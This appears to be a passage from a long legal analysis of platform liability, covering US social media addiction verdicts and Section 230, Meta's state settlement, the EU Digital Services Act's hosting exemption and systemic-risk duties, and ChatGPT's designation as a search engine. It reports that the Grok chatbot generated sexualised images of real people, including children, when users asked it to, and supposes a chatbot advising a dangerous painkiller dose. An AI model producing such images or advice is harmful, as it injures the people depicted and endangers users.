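That jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., said that using Instagram and YouTube throughout her childhood had left her with anxiety and depression. According to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), jurors voted 10–2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. They awarded her $6 million for negligence. Half was compensation and half was punitive damages, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30% to YouTube ($1.8 million). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

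K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a trial meant to show both sides how juries may respond to the many similar suits. The jurors decided whether the companies had been careless and had harmed her, not what Section 230 means, and their verdict binds no other court.

After losing, Meta again argued that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory because K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms themselves, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies also asked for a new trial. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and also denied a new trial. Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that the companies were appealing.

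A day before the Los Angeles verdict, jurors in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received and how Meta responded. The jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards the penalty, according to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*. Some were false or misleading statements, and others were "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience.

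The money is a penalty payable to the state, so it doesn't compensate any injured children. The findings about misleading statements also don't test the design theory much, because a company that misdescribes the safety of its own app is the speaker, and Section 230 is a weak defence even on a broad reading. Meta said it would appeal this verdict too.

### Massachusetts and Nevada

In April, two state high courts ruled on the legal question itself. The Massachusetts attorney general had accused Meta of designing Instagram to exploit young users' vulnerability to addiction and of misleading the public about how well it kept younger children out. Meta replied that deciding how, when, for how long and to whom to show posts is what a publisher does.

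On 10 April the state's Supreme Judicial Court rejected that defence. *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the judges looked to the common law, under which a publisher is liable for the content of what someone else wrote. On their reading, Section 230 removes only that kind of liability. Meta argued that the claims must involve third-party content because the features exist to display it. The court answered that the test is whether the alleged harm comes from that content, and the state had alleged that it came from the features.

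Nevada's complaints named endless scrolling, autoplay, disappearing posts, visible "like" counts and notifications. On 24 April, all seven justices of the Nevada Supreme Court let the claims proceed in their *Order Denying Petitions*. They followed their 2025 ruling against TikTok, holding that the state was suing Meta over a "distinct duty to design a reasonably safe product". The First Amendment did not stop the suit either, because the state had said it was not trying to hold Meta liable for content or for how Meta curates it.

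The Massachusetts decision binds that state's lower courts on what Section 230 means, unless the US Supreme Court disagrees. In Nevada the binding precedent is the 2025 TikTok ruling, because the April order is unpublished and only applies that ruling to Meta. Neither April decision established that Instagram had harmed anyone. In Nevada a judge may dismiss a complaint only if it is beyond reasonable doubt that no provable facts would entitle the plaintiff to win, so the justices largely accepted the state's description of its case. In *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings* (2026), Goldman, the law professor who criticised the Ninth Circuit's judges in *Doe 1*, calls the Nevada justices' February decision in a parallel case against Snap "results-driven".

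### Can anyone separate the scrolling from the posts?

Meta took its objections to the US Supreme Court in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (No. 26-185), which compares endless scrolling to a newspaper's decisions about how many articles to print and how to keep people reading. Meta argues that any stopping point, such as 20 photos or 15 videos, would be arbitrary. It counts eight federal appeals courts and state courts on its side of the Section 230 question and four on Nevada's, though it presented this count to persuade the Court to take the case.

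Meta also argues in its petition that the Nevada justices reached two contradictory conclusions and that "both cannot be right". They denied Meta Section 230 protection because the features were its own choices, and First Amendment protection because the features were not expressive enough.

Developers can be liable for harms caused by their designs. Section 230 protection depends on who supplied the information at issue, while First Amendment protection depends on whether the law is restricting expression. A button that makes an account hard to delete is Meta's own work and expresses hardly anything, so neither protection fits it well.

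Meta's argument is stronger for endless scrolling, because an endless feed wouldn't be addictive without posts in it. But if that were enough for immunity, a social media company could hardly ever be sued, since almost everything it does involves users' posts. The Ninth Circuit rejected such a broad rule in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), where a website for models had allegedly failed to warn users about rapists who were using it to find victims.

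A more useful check is to imagine the same feature filled with harmless posts, in the spirit of Lindley's remark about cat videos. A boy who stays up until 3 a.m. because the next video always starts by itself would lose just as much sleep if the videos were cooking clips, so his complaint is about design. If a girl develops an eating disorder after seeing hundreds of posts that praise extreme thinness, cooking clips probably would not have harmed her. Her lawyers can describe the feed as a defective product, but her injury depends on what other people posted.

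Lawsuits often mix complaints about design with complaints about content. Nevada complained that Meta's features keep children online for longer, and also that they expose children to "negative body image-related content". K.G.M. said her addiction had led to a distorted view of her own body as well as to depression and anxiety. Judges who accept a plaintiff's word that a case is only about design will therefore allow claims over some harm that comes from posts. Gonzalez Rogers's method makes the opposite mistake by excluding the sleepless boy's complaint about the endless feed, which he would have whatever the feed contained.

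Recommendation algorithms are the hardest feature to classify as design or content, because their whole function is to choose posts. A plaintiff might argue that an algorithm that learns what each child can't resist is dangerous whatever it shows. But a company could make it safer only by choosing posts differently, which *Force* and *Doe 1* treat as publishing.

The design theory would do little to help the woman in version B of the painkiller case. If the network had filled her feed with cooking clips, she would not have taken the pills, so her injury came from what the post said. She needs a court that follows *Anderson* or Berzon. Lawyers suing over chatbots have adopted the design theory too, and this problem is smaller for them because no other user wrote the chatbot's words.

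### A defence to liability, not an escape from the lawsuit

Meta and TikTok tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before any trial. Federal appeals courts normally wait until a case is over, so that the losing side appeals only once. They make an exception for a few rulings that a later appeal could not fix, including denials of immunity from suit, which is the right to avoid litigation altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives the example of government officials, who can appeal immediately if a judge denies them qualified immunity.

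On 10 August 2026, Nguyen (2026), writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026), so a company can raise it on appeal after the trial rather than before it. The panel decided only this procedural question and had no power to review which features Section 230 protects. The Tenth Circuit takes the same view of early appeals, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, adds that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to take this case as well.

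The Nevada Supreme Court, by contrast, had agreed to hear Meta's challenge before trial, because an appeal after trial may be an inadequate remedy if an immunity should have blocked the case altogether. It then ruled against Meta on the merits.

Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, can afford a few more years of litigation. The health forum in version A may not be able to, especially if volunteers run it. If a judge dismisses the complaint at the start, the forum pays lawyers only to write and argue one motion. If the case continues, it must also pay for discovery, the exchange of documents and sworn testimony before trial. The forum could run out of money long before a court upheld its defence, so it might settle a claim it would have won, or close.

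The success of design claims adds to this risk. Someone injured by a member's post can allege that the forum's "design" was careless, and a judge who must assume the allegations are true may let the case continue. Trial judges in the western states can still dismiss weak complaints early, so small services keep most of their protection as long as those judges apply the law correctly. But the services have lost a dependable way to correct a judge's mistake. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal immediately, while a service that fails to get a dismissal usually has to wait to appeal. It can ask for a special early appeal, but both the trial judge and the appeals court must agree.

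Early dismissal also prevents discovery, which is how outsiders learn what a company knew. K.G.M.'s lawyers credited their win to evidence that the companies understood the risks, and the jurors in Santa Fe saw a great deal of Meta's internal correspondence. A legislature could try to keep the benefits of both early dismissal and discovery by giving small services, but not the largest companies, a right to appeal early.

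### The $17.1 billion settlement

The states' case against Meta reached trial before Gonzalez Rogers in August. Four states went first, and the head of Instagram was still testifying when the parties settled on 26 August. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, puts the total at $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Mealey's (2026) reports in *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* that a judge approved the agreement the same day.

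Meta will pay over ten years and may not pay the full amount. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the states will receive about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay the same amount. Meta therefore has a financial interest in its rivals refusing, although it would also like them to face the same restrictions.

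For five years, Meta must limit children to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with forced pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. It must block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably, and restrict beauty filters and visible "like" counts. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada wins $184M in settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that teenagers will be able to choose a feed in date order. An independent auditor and the states will check whether the measures work.

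The settlement decides no legal question, because Meta agreed to the terms and no court ruled that the law required them. Some of the terms go beyond what the plaintiffs could have won on design claims alone. Meta promised default time limits and night-time blocks, although Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that Section 230 bars claims over their absence. The states had additional leverage because they also accused Meta of deceiving the public and of collecting young children's data without parental consent. Meta had told the court that penalties in the trial could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts thought that highly unlikely.

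The agreement is already affecting other cases. Florida did not join it, and in October its attorney general asked a state court to order similar changes, arguing that the settlement proves Meta can make them (Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*). The settlement is useful evidence that a safer design is feasible, which is often a large part of a design-defect claim, but it does not rebut a Section 230 defence.

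### What remains of petition 26-185

Nevada is among the states that settled, so Petition 26-185 is probably moot, meaning that the two sides no longer have a dispute for the justices to resolve. No ruling on the petition had been reported by early December. Massachusetts settled too, so its high court's decision is also unlikely to reach the Supreme Court. Both state rulings should remain in force, because the justices do not normally set aside a decision just because the losing side later settled.

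In May, the Supreme Court had turned down another Meta appeal, this one from Vermont. That case concerned whether Vermont's courts could hear a suit against an out-of-state company, according to Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026), so the refusal has no bearing on design claims.

K.G.M.'s case may now offer the best chance of an answer, because it has a final verdict and a full record of evidence about how particular features affected one user. If the companies press their Section 230 defence on appeal, California's appeals judges will have to decide whether she could hold them liable for endless scrolling or whether Section 230 protects that feature as a form of publishing.

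## The EU hosting exemption and when a service loses it

In the EU, a host is exempt from liability for its users' illegal material only if it doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. A forum that ignores a complaint about a member's post could therefore lose its protection, whereas an American forum would usually keep its immunity under Section 230. The EU rule dates from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Legislators moved it into the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022 with few changes, so courts still rely on judgments about the directive.

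### Conduits, caches and hosts

Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA each exempt a different activity.

| Activity | Examples | Main conditions for the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4): carrying information or giving access to a network | Wireless access points, virtual private networks, internet calls | The service does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
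| Caching (Article 5): keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery | Content delivery networks | The service does not change the information, and removes its copy once it knows that the original has gone |
| Hosting (Article 6): storing information at a user's request | Web hosting, file sharing, social networks | The service does not know of the illegal content, or removes it promptly once it does |

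A social network that picks an audience for each post cannot be a conduit. The network in version B of the painkiller case must therefore rely on the hosting rule in Article 6, as must the forum in version A. That rule has no condition about choosing who receives the information.

A host's knowledge counts only if it concerns something illegal under EU law or the law of a member country. A forum member's mistaken claim that a high dose is harmless is not usually illegal. Even if somebody warned the moderators in version A that the advice was dangerous, the moderators would probably still not know of any illegal content, so the forum would keep its exemption. The European rule is stricter than the American one mainly for material such as libel, pirated films and offers of counterfeit goods.

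### How a notice becomes knowledge

Suppose the member's post also illegally offers prescription-only painkillers to people without a prescription, and another member reports it. Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy way to report illegal content electronically. The form must let the person explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, leave a name and email address, and confirm that they believe the report is accurate.

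The notice gives the forum knowledge of that post if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about an offer of tablets without a prescription easily passes this test. A restaurant owner's complaint that a bad review is libellous may not, because the host can't tell whether the review is true. A complaint that the forum is full of illegal offers also fails if it doesn't identify any of them, because general awareness that some users break the law is not enough.

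Once the forum knows that a post is illegal, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the post or block access to it. Article 6 sets no deadline in hours or days. If the forum does nothing, it loses the exemption for that post but keeps it for all the others.

Losing the exemption does not by itself make the forum liable. In the DSA's preamble, the Council of the EU (2022) and the European Parliament explain that the exemptions determine only when a service cannot be liable, and that other EU or national rules determine when it is. A buyer who became ill from the tablets would therefore need a claim under, for example, French or Polish tort law, and would have to prove whatever that law requires about fault and cause. In some countries the forum might owe the buyer nothing. A court can still order an exempt host to take a post down, because Article 6 protects the host only from liability.

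### Moderation and monitoring

Under Article 7, a European host does not lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. This avoids the result of the Prodigy ruling.

The protection is narrower than Section 230's. If the forum's moderators find the offer of tablets during a routine check and leave it up, the forum loses the exemption because it knew about the offer. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to look closely, although the DSA separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks.

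Article 8 prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. Courts and authorities can still order a host to deal with a specific infringement.

### Google's advertisements and eBay's help for sellers

In *Google adwords* (2010), better known as *Google France*, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, added a requirement that the host's role be neutral. Google let advertisers pay for an ad to appear whenever someone searched for a chosen keyword. Sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods could choose the brand's name, combined with words such as "copy".

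The judges held that Google could use the hosting exemption only if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", with no knowledge of the advertisers' data or control over them. Neither charging for ads nor matching keywords with searches disqualified it. But any part Google played in drafting the ads or selecting the keywords would be relevant. The judges left the French courts to apply the test.

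A year later, in *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a marketplace plays an active role when it helps sellers to optimise or promote their offers, and cannot use the exemption for those offers. L'Oréal had sued over offers on eBay that infringed its trade marks, and eBay had given some sellers this kind of help. eBay could still store sellers' offers, set the terms of sale and take a percentage without losing the exemption.

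Even a neutral marketplace loses the exemption in a damages case if it knew of facts from which "a diligent economic operator" should have realised that an offer was unlawful, and then failed to act. The judges also allowed national courts to order a marketplace to take measures against future infringements, but not to make it actively monitor all its customers' data.

Read literally, *L'Oréal* would threaten every recommender system, because recommending a post is a way of promoting it.

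### Recommendations after YouTube and Cyando

In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered automated recommendations in two joined German copyright cases. One concerned videos on YouTube. In the other, the publisher Elsevier had found its medical textbooks on Cyando's file-sharing service.

YouTube did not create or select the videos, and did not view them before users uploaded them. The judges held that it did not acquire specific knowledge of illegal videos merely by automatically indexing uploads, offering a search function and recommending videos "on the basis of users' profiles or preferences". They also held that its software for detecting pirated material did not make its role active. EU legislators later copied the point about recommendations into the DSA's preamble almost word for word.

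This passage doesn't quite settle the matter, because it is about knowledge, and a host also fails the neutral-role test if it has control. A claimant could argue that a network controls a post when it decides who will see it, and the judges in 2021 cited *L'Oréal* with approval. The two judgments are most consistent if "promoting" means helping a particular seller with particular offers, as eBay did, and not running software that processes every upload in the same way. On that reading, the network in version B keeps its exemption for an ordinary automated feed, but it would be at more risk if its staff picked posts to boost or helped a seller write and promote an advertisement.

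Reda and Selinger (2021), in *YouTube/Cyando*, point out that the judgment applies different standards of knowledge to the hosting exemption and to copyright infringement. The exemption depends on whether the platform knows of specific illegal content. But a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows, or ought to know, in a general way that users are pirating content and fails to take the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take. It then loses the exemption as well.

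The same is true of a platform that knowingly promotes illegal sharing, and its business model may be evidence that it does. Cyando paid uploaders up to €40 for every 1,000 downloads, and the judges told the German courts to examine whether its business model depended on illegal files. A company that tuned its recommender system to profit from pirated films would face the same difficulty.

### Russmedia and personal data

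On 1 August 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then ruled for Russmedia because it was merely a host. Article 6 requires hosts to respond quickly, as Russmedia did.

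The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach on 2 December 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement and so had duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publishing, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if not, unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The hosting exemption does not excuse it from any of these duties.

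Lawyers disagree about how new the ruling is. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) treats it as a departure from long-standing case law that introduces strict monitoring before publication. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principle, because the Court had already kept data-protection duties strictly separate from hosting liability. The second reading is correct as legal doctrine, but a marketplace can't find the sensitive advertisements without examining all the others, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on general monitoring.

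The ruling interprets the 2000 directive. Hosts may argue that the DSA is more generous, since its preamble extends the exemptions to "any type of liability", but this argument looks weak because the DSA also does not affect EU data-protection law.

*Russmedia* could help the woman in version B. The network used her late-night searches about pain to choose the post for her, and the GDPR gives special protection to data about health. If the network had no lawful basis for using those searches, she could sue over its handling of her data rather than over the member's post, and the hosting exemption would probably not protect it. She would still have to prove that the unlawful use of her data caused her liver to fail. American design claims are similar because they also concern something the company did itself.

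### Can a developer host its own model's words?

Article 6 covers information that a user provides and asks the service to store. A chatbot company may well be a host for the questions and files that users submit. But in version D, the woman supplied only a question, and the developer's model wrote the advice about the dose. The DSA's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself from the exemption. If helping to draft a short advertisement counts against Google's neutrality, writing the whole answer should count more heavily against a chatbot developer.

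The developer could reply that its software works automatically and that no employee knows what the model will write. But the neutral-role test concerns how a service handles its users' information, and the dangerous dose did not come from the user. The developer also has considerable control over the answers through training and instructions. The developer would have a stronger case if a user pasted in a libellous paragraph and asked the chatbot to correct the spelling, because the libel would then come from the user.

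The AI summary in version C is harder to classify because it doesn't fit any of the three exemptions well. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how such systems retrieve web pages that match the question, add them to the prompt, and ask the model to base its answer on them. The dose therefore came from the web page's author. But hosting requires that the author asked the search company to store the text, which didn't happen here. The model also reworded the text, which a conduit or cache may not do.

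Even ordinary search results are not guaranteed an exemption. Legislators wrote in the preamble that search engines are exempt "to the extent that" their services qualify as conduit, caching or hosting, and that courts should decide this case by case, based on a service's technical functions. A search company could more easily argue that an exemption covers its list of links than that it covers the summary above the list.

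### The designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission enforces the DSA's additional rules for the largest services. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that it classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

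ChatGPT was legally difficult to classify because it writes answers, while a traditional search engine returns links. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for defining a search engine by what it does for its users. The DSA's wording supports this, since it allows a search engine to return results in any format. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web.

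Vermeulen and Lemoine had favoured the search-engine label since 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT web access. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of its users, and that the chat function often answers without searching. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) writes that the DSA should now cover, for example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about which of them to vote for.

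Stan also argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are third-party content, and so given OpenAI a safe harbour. This is partly right, because the DSA defines online platforms as a type of host. But search engines can claim the exemptions too, and under either label a court hearing a claim for damages would still have to ask where the harmful words came from.

OpenAI may even be able to cite the search-engine label in its defence in a damages case. Under the DSA, a search engine is a kind of intermediary service, and every intermediary service must be a conduit, a cache or a host. By designating ChatGPT as a search engine, the Commission accepted that at least its search function belongs in one of those groups. This argument would help OpenAI more with a retrieved link or quotation than with advice the model composed.

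A chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X, comes closer to qualifying for the hosting exemption. When Grok replies publicly to a user, X stores and displays the reply like any other post. But the company behind X also develops Grok, and Article 6 does not exempt a host from liability for information provided by users who act under its authority or control. X would therefore struggle to argue that Grok's replies come from an independent user.

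## Systemic-risk duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The hosting exemption leaves the DSA's other duties in place. The largest services, supervised by the European Commission, must assess and reduce the risks their own design creates, whether or not any single post is illegal.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a survey of 409 laws and policies on harmful online information, calls this approach "platform systems governance". It distinguishes this from "truth-policing", in which officials decide whether a particular claim is false.

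In version B of the painkiller case, the Commission can ask how often the recommender system shows dangerous medical advice to people who have been searching for help with pain, and what the network has done about it. It doesn't need to judge the post about the dose, which is probably lawful.

### Which services and which risks

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of the population (Peers, 2026). The Commission designates each service, and the company then has four months to comply. The health forum in version A is almost certainly too small to be covered.

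Article 34 requires a designated service to assess its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

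The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affect these risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. It lists examples, such as changing the ranking of posts, but mostly leaves the choice to the company.

Two other articles deal specifically with recommender systems. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main criteria that determine what users see. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. The woman in version B could have chosen such a feed, which her late-night searches would not have affected. The option protects only people who know about it and use it.

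Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*).

### One risk assessment, step by step

Suppose a video app has 60 million monthly users in the EU, including 5 million under 18. (The figures in this example are invented.) Its recommender system ranks videos by each user's predicted watch time.

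A 14-year-old watches a few sad videos to the end after a quarrel with friends, so the app shows her more of them. The company's staff identify and record this as a risk to minors and to mental well-being. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that Amnesty International documented the pattern on TikTok in two studies, which the staff can use as a starting point.

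To measure the risk, the staff open 200 test accounts with a stated age of 14. Half the accounts play every sad video to the end, and the other half play videos at random. After three hours, sad videos make up 40% of the first group's feed and 6% of the second's. This shows what the algorithm can do but not how often it does it, so the staff also examine real accounts. They find that on an average day, 2% of under-18s, or 100,000 children, have a feed in which more than a third of the videos are about sadness or self-harm.

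For minors, the engineers change the ranking to give less weight to viewing time and more to users' explicit choices, such as the topics they choose and the videos they mark "not interested". They also allow no more than one sad video in any ten.

To check the effect, the company gives the new ranking to a random half of its under-18 users for eight weeks. In that half, the share of children with a feed dominated by sad videos falls to 0.4%. But the limit has also hidden charity videos explaining where to get help, because the software classed them as sad. Article 35 requires the company to consider the effect of its measures on fundamental rights, including free expression, and hiding these videos could make the original risk worse. The engineers exempt the charity videos and repeat the test.

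The company must undergo an audit. The auditor reviews the data, interviews staff and may rerun the test accounts, then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company must later publish the assessment and the audit, though it can leave out confidential information. The Commission isn't bound by the auditor's opinion and can investigate anyway.

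### From X's blue tick to TikTok's feed

The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X on 5 December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules and had little to do with risk assessment. X sold blue ticks that looked like proof of identity without properly checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still contesting the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

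Online shops received the first large fines for poor handling of systemic risks. Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million on 20 July 2026 over unsafe and counterfeit goods, a few months after fining Temu €200 million for similar breaches. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate. These cases were comparatively easy because an unsafe toy is illegal to sell and an inspector can test it, whereas the effect of a video feed on a teenager's mood is much harder to establish.

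The cases against TikTok and Meta have only reached preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's accusations. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before any final decision.

| Service | Alleged failing | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 |
| TikTok | Failing to keep children's accounts private from adults | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
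| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, 3 December 2026 |
| X | Sexualised images made with Grok | Investigation open |

In February the Commission said that TikTok's constant supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July the Commission made similar accusations against Meta, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

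The November finding is more ambitious because it concerns how TikTok chooses videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described it as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but the Commission thinks it neither analysed them properly nor took adequate precautions. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective and wants the feed to give more weight to explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

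In the American addiction cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and over algorithms that promote compulsive use. The Commission can challenge both because Article 34 covers risks from a service's design and from how people use it, so it doesn't have to separate harm caused by the scrolling from harm caused by the posts.

### Grok and the limits of a "related system"

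In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 and had announced no final decision by 3 December.

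Usually one company's model makes a fake image and another company's platform spreads it, but in this case the same corporate group generated the images, hosted them and showed them to other users. A court hearing a damages claim would have to decide whether X acted as the images' host or their maker. The systemic-risk duties do not depend on that distinction, because X had to assess and reduce the danger in either role.

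X apparently did not do so. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in three of its annual reports, one of which classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI features make intimate fakes cheaper to produce but, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), mostly treats them as material made elsewhere.

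Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", which the DSA does not define precisely. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out integrated services as they choose. This argument seems right for the version of Grok that X users could summon under a post, but less obvious for Grok's separate app, which people can use without opening X.

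### What ChatGPT's designation requires

OpenAI faces the same question about scope. The European Commission says the extra duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 because it has been designated a very large online search engine. OpenAI will have to assess its risks, reduce them, pay for audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI is also introducing advertising in Europe, so it must publish a searchable record of the advertisements.

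Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which OpenAI would have to assess even if the function is not designated separately. If the Commission decides that Grok is a related system of X, OpenAI will find it harder to leave the chat function out of its assessment. In version D of the painkiller case, the chatbot may have written its advice without searching the web, so whether the chat function counts as a related system determines whether OpenAI's assessment must cover conversations like the one in that case.

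The search-engine label also exempts OpenAI from some duties. Article 28, which requires a high level of safety for minors, applies only to online platforms. OpenAI must still treat harm to minors as a systemic risk under Article 34, but the Commission's detailed July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors interpret Article 28.

### Compensation under Article 54

None of these fines goes to anyone who was hurt. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a service's breach of the DSA, but they have to sue in a national court and prove both the breach and that it caused their loss. In version B, the woman might show that the network never assessed the risk of recommending dangerous medical advice. She would also have to show that a proper assessment would have led to a measure that kept this post out of her feed.

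A final Commission decision would help her prove the breach, because Article 82 bars national courts from contradicting it. A preliminary finding would not have that effect. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding promises from the company without finding a breach, in which case she would have to prove it herself.

It is also unsettled whether an individual can rely on Articles 34 and 35. A company can argue that these articles protect society as a whole and that only the Commission may enforce them. The wording of Article 54 favours claimants, since it covers a provider's "obligations under this Regulation" and makes no exception for systemic-risk duties. Even so, a judge may be reluctant to decide which measures were reasonable for a service with 100 million users while the Commission is still investigating.

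Private parties can more easily enforce the DSA's more specific duties. In October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group that had sued Meta under the DSA's rules on recommender systems and manipulative design. The judge ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to remember their choice. Meta said it would appeal. Bits of Freedom did not seek damages, but the Dutch foundation SOMI has done so in collective suits in Germany against TikTok and X, which rely partly on the DSA.

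Article 54 also covers only people who use the service. Someone who has never used X, but whose photograph a stranger altered with Grok, would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR or national privacy law.

### Vague duties, self-assessment and slow cases

The DSA does not define how much risk is too much. A company can therefore spend heavily on precautions and still learn years later that the Commission considers them inadequate. Dittmer wants binding design rules for all platforms because case-by-case findings encourage quick fixes. The usual reply is that detailed rules soon become outdated, whereas a general duty could cover ChatGPT, which did not exist when legislators wrote the DSA. Guidelines are a reasonable compromise. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

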